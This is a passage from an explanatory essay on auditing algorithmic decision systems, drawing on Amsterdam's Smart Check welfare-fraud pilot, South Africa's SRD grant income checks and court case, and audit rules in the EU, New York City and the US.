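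The rise in investigations is better established than the reversal of the bias, because a sample of 1,600 is enough to estimate the overall share of flagged applications to within about 2.5 percentage points. The rise probably occurred because the model had learned from data in which most people were worth investigating, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off could have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain, since it could reflect chance, different applicants or an overcorrection.

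It was reasonable for the city to stop on weak evidence of bias, because it had made fairness a condition of continuing and, according to de Koning, could not "definitely" show that the model was not discriminating. If an institution waits for a statistically significant gap before stopping, applicants bear the risk that the model is biased.

### The decision to stop

The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan when the city consulted them. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. It first saw the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications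 were fraudulent. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

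Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the unusual arrangement that let outsiders learn this much. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This method protects privacy, but outsiders have to trust the officials who run the tests. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so auditors who use this method should ask for the data and code to be frozen at the start.

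### A monitoring plan

A successful pilot says little about the third year of use. Suppose the clinic service adopts the plan with an α of 2, which should give each remote resident 4.6 units a year, or 1.15 a quarter. Today's plan gives them 1 unit a quarter. The service could set these limits before it starts:

| What staff track each quarter | Limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit per remote resident | Below 1 unit | A named manager finds the cause within a month |
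| Benefit per remote resident | Below 0.8 units | The service returns to today's timetable |
| Share of planned clinic days cancelled | Remote rate more than twice the town rate | The manager reviews every cancellation |
| Complaints from any one village | Double the previous quarter | Staff visit the village |

The farms and the village need separate figures, because an average for the whole remote area can hide the loss of every farm visit. The outcomes also have to cover a long enough period, which the monitoring of the liver score did not. A fall in benefit may have an outside cause, such as the closed bridge, that would have affected the old timetable too. Keeping a few similar places on the old timetable would show whether the new one caused the fall.

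Repeatedly testing one group produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does. With monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Acting only after two alarms in a row cuts that to less than 3%, but delays the response to a real problem by at least a month. For severe harms, such as deaths or lost income, one bad month should be enough to start an investigation.

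Auditors should count staff overrides separately, by subgroup and direction. Suppose a model recommends extra appointments for 100 remote patients and 100 town patients, and staff cancel 30 of the remote patients' appointments and 10 of the town patients'. The recommendations are equal, but 70 remote patients get appointments compared with 90 in town. An override may correct an error or introduce one, so auditors should follow what happens to the patients. An override rate near zero can mean that staff trust the model too much. The Municipality of Amsterdam planned training and written instructions to prevent this.

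Someone must have the authority to suspend the system without the consent of the team that built it, and there must be a working procedure to fall back on. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend contracts that let an institution switch off a supplier's product without losing data or services it needs, and that guarantee access to change logs and incident reports. Developers may improve only what an audit measures. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this response in a theoretical model.

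### What affected people know that the data do not

The Participation Council and its allies objected to the purpose of Smart Check as well as its errors. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. No fairness test of Smart Check could have shown that these people were missing out, because they are not in its data.

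Recipients also have more at stake than the officials who approve a system. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated welfare decisions, though their scepticism does not prove that a system is harmful. A council of 15 people cannot know every applicant's situation, but recipients can explain what a record means, which can reveal errors that would remain in a larger sample.

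South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a much larger example, pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no income. The system applies fixed rules instead of optimising an objective, but it raises the same problem of measuring need by proxy. It automatically checks bank accounts and government databases to determine whether someone received more than R624 in a month. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for somebody else, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

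Suppose two adults in one household each earn R400 a month, and one sends the other R300 for groceries. The bank check counts R700 in the second account and rejects that person, although the household has only R400 per adult. The bank records are accurate but don't show the reason for the payment, which the two adults could easily explain.

Under rules introduced in April 2022, people could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the scheme, Twala (2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process, but the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each change contributed. A settlement later raised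 the limit to R624.

The claimants, the think tank Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, relied on a 2021 research estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual cases. Even so, the appeals should have exposed errors on anything like that scale. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants put wrongful exclusion at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed. The high failure rate is weak evidence here that the first decisions were sound, because an appeal that admits no new evidence mostly repeats the original check.

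These figures also leave out people without a phone or internet access, because they could not apply. Even with perfect checks, the budget could have covered only 57% of people in need. In a passage quoted in IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court criticised the government for accepting that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on while budgeting for 10.5 million.

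In January 2025 the High Court found several of the rules unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. It also required that new evidence be allowed in appeals, according to *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the Treasury put the cost of the changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Counsel for the social development department warned that handling about 15 million people's cases by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. The claimants replied that they wanted gradual increases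 and that the Treasury had presented the highest possible costs.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled on the SRD grant by 25 November 2026, as Damons reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

### Who has to audit

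The South African claimants got an outside review of the system by suing. Some laws instead require an institution to examine a system before or during use, but not all of them require anyone to justify the system's objective.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with many used in hiring and lending. Developers must check their data for bias, record what the system is designed to optimise, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. For most of these uses, developers assess their own compliance. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. These duties would reveal a proxy target, but they do not require anyone to show that the proxy was better than the alternatives. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that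 the Act only encourages the involvement of affected people. A tool like the clinic planner might fall outside the high-risk rules, because it assigns days to places and does not judge individuals.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed the duties.

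Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use hiring tools to commission an independent audit of them every year and publish the results. The audit only compares rates by sex and race. The law sets no pass mark, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

Compliance appears to be poor. In 2024 researchers led by Lucas Wright looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

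American disparate impact law covers practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker must first show that a hiring practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A court can therefore examine the objective a recommendation system optimises, but only after someone sues, and only for groups the law protects.

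Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. Workers can still sue under Title VII. Some states have strengthened their rules. California's employment rules of October 2025 require employers to keep records from automated systems for four years and let courts consider whether employers tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Neither state requires regular audits.

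Federal agencies have a separate duty when they use AI themselves. An April 2025 White House memorandum gave them a year to start testing high-impact systems before use, documenting each system's purpose and expected benefit, monitoring the results and offering people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. The requirements cover each system's objective as well as its results, but they do not apply to state welfare offices, private hospitals or employers.
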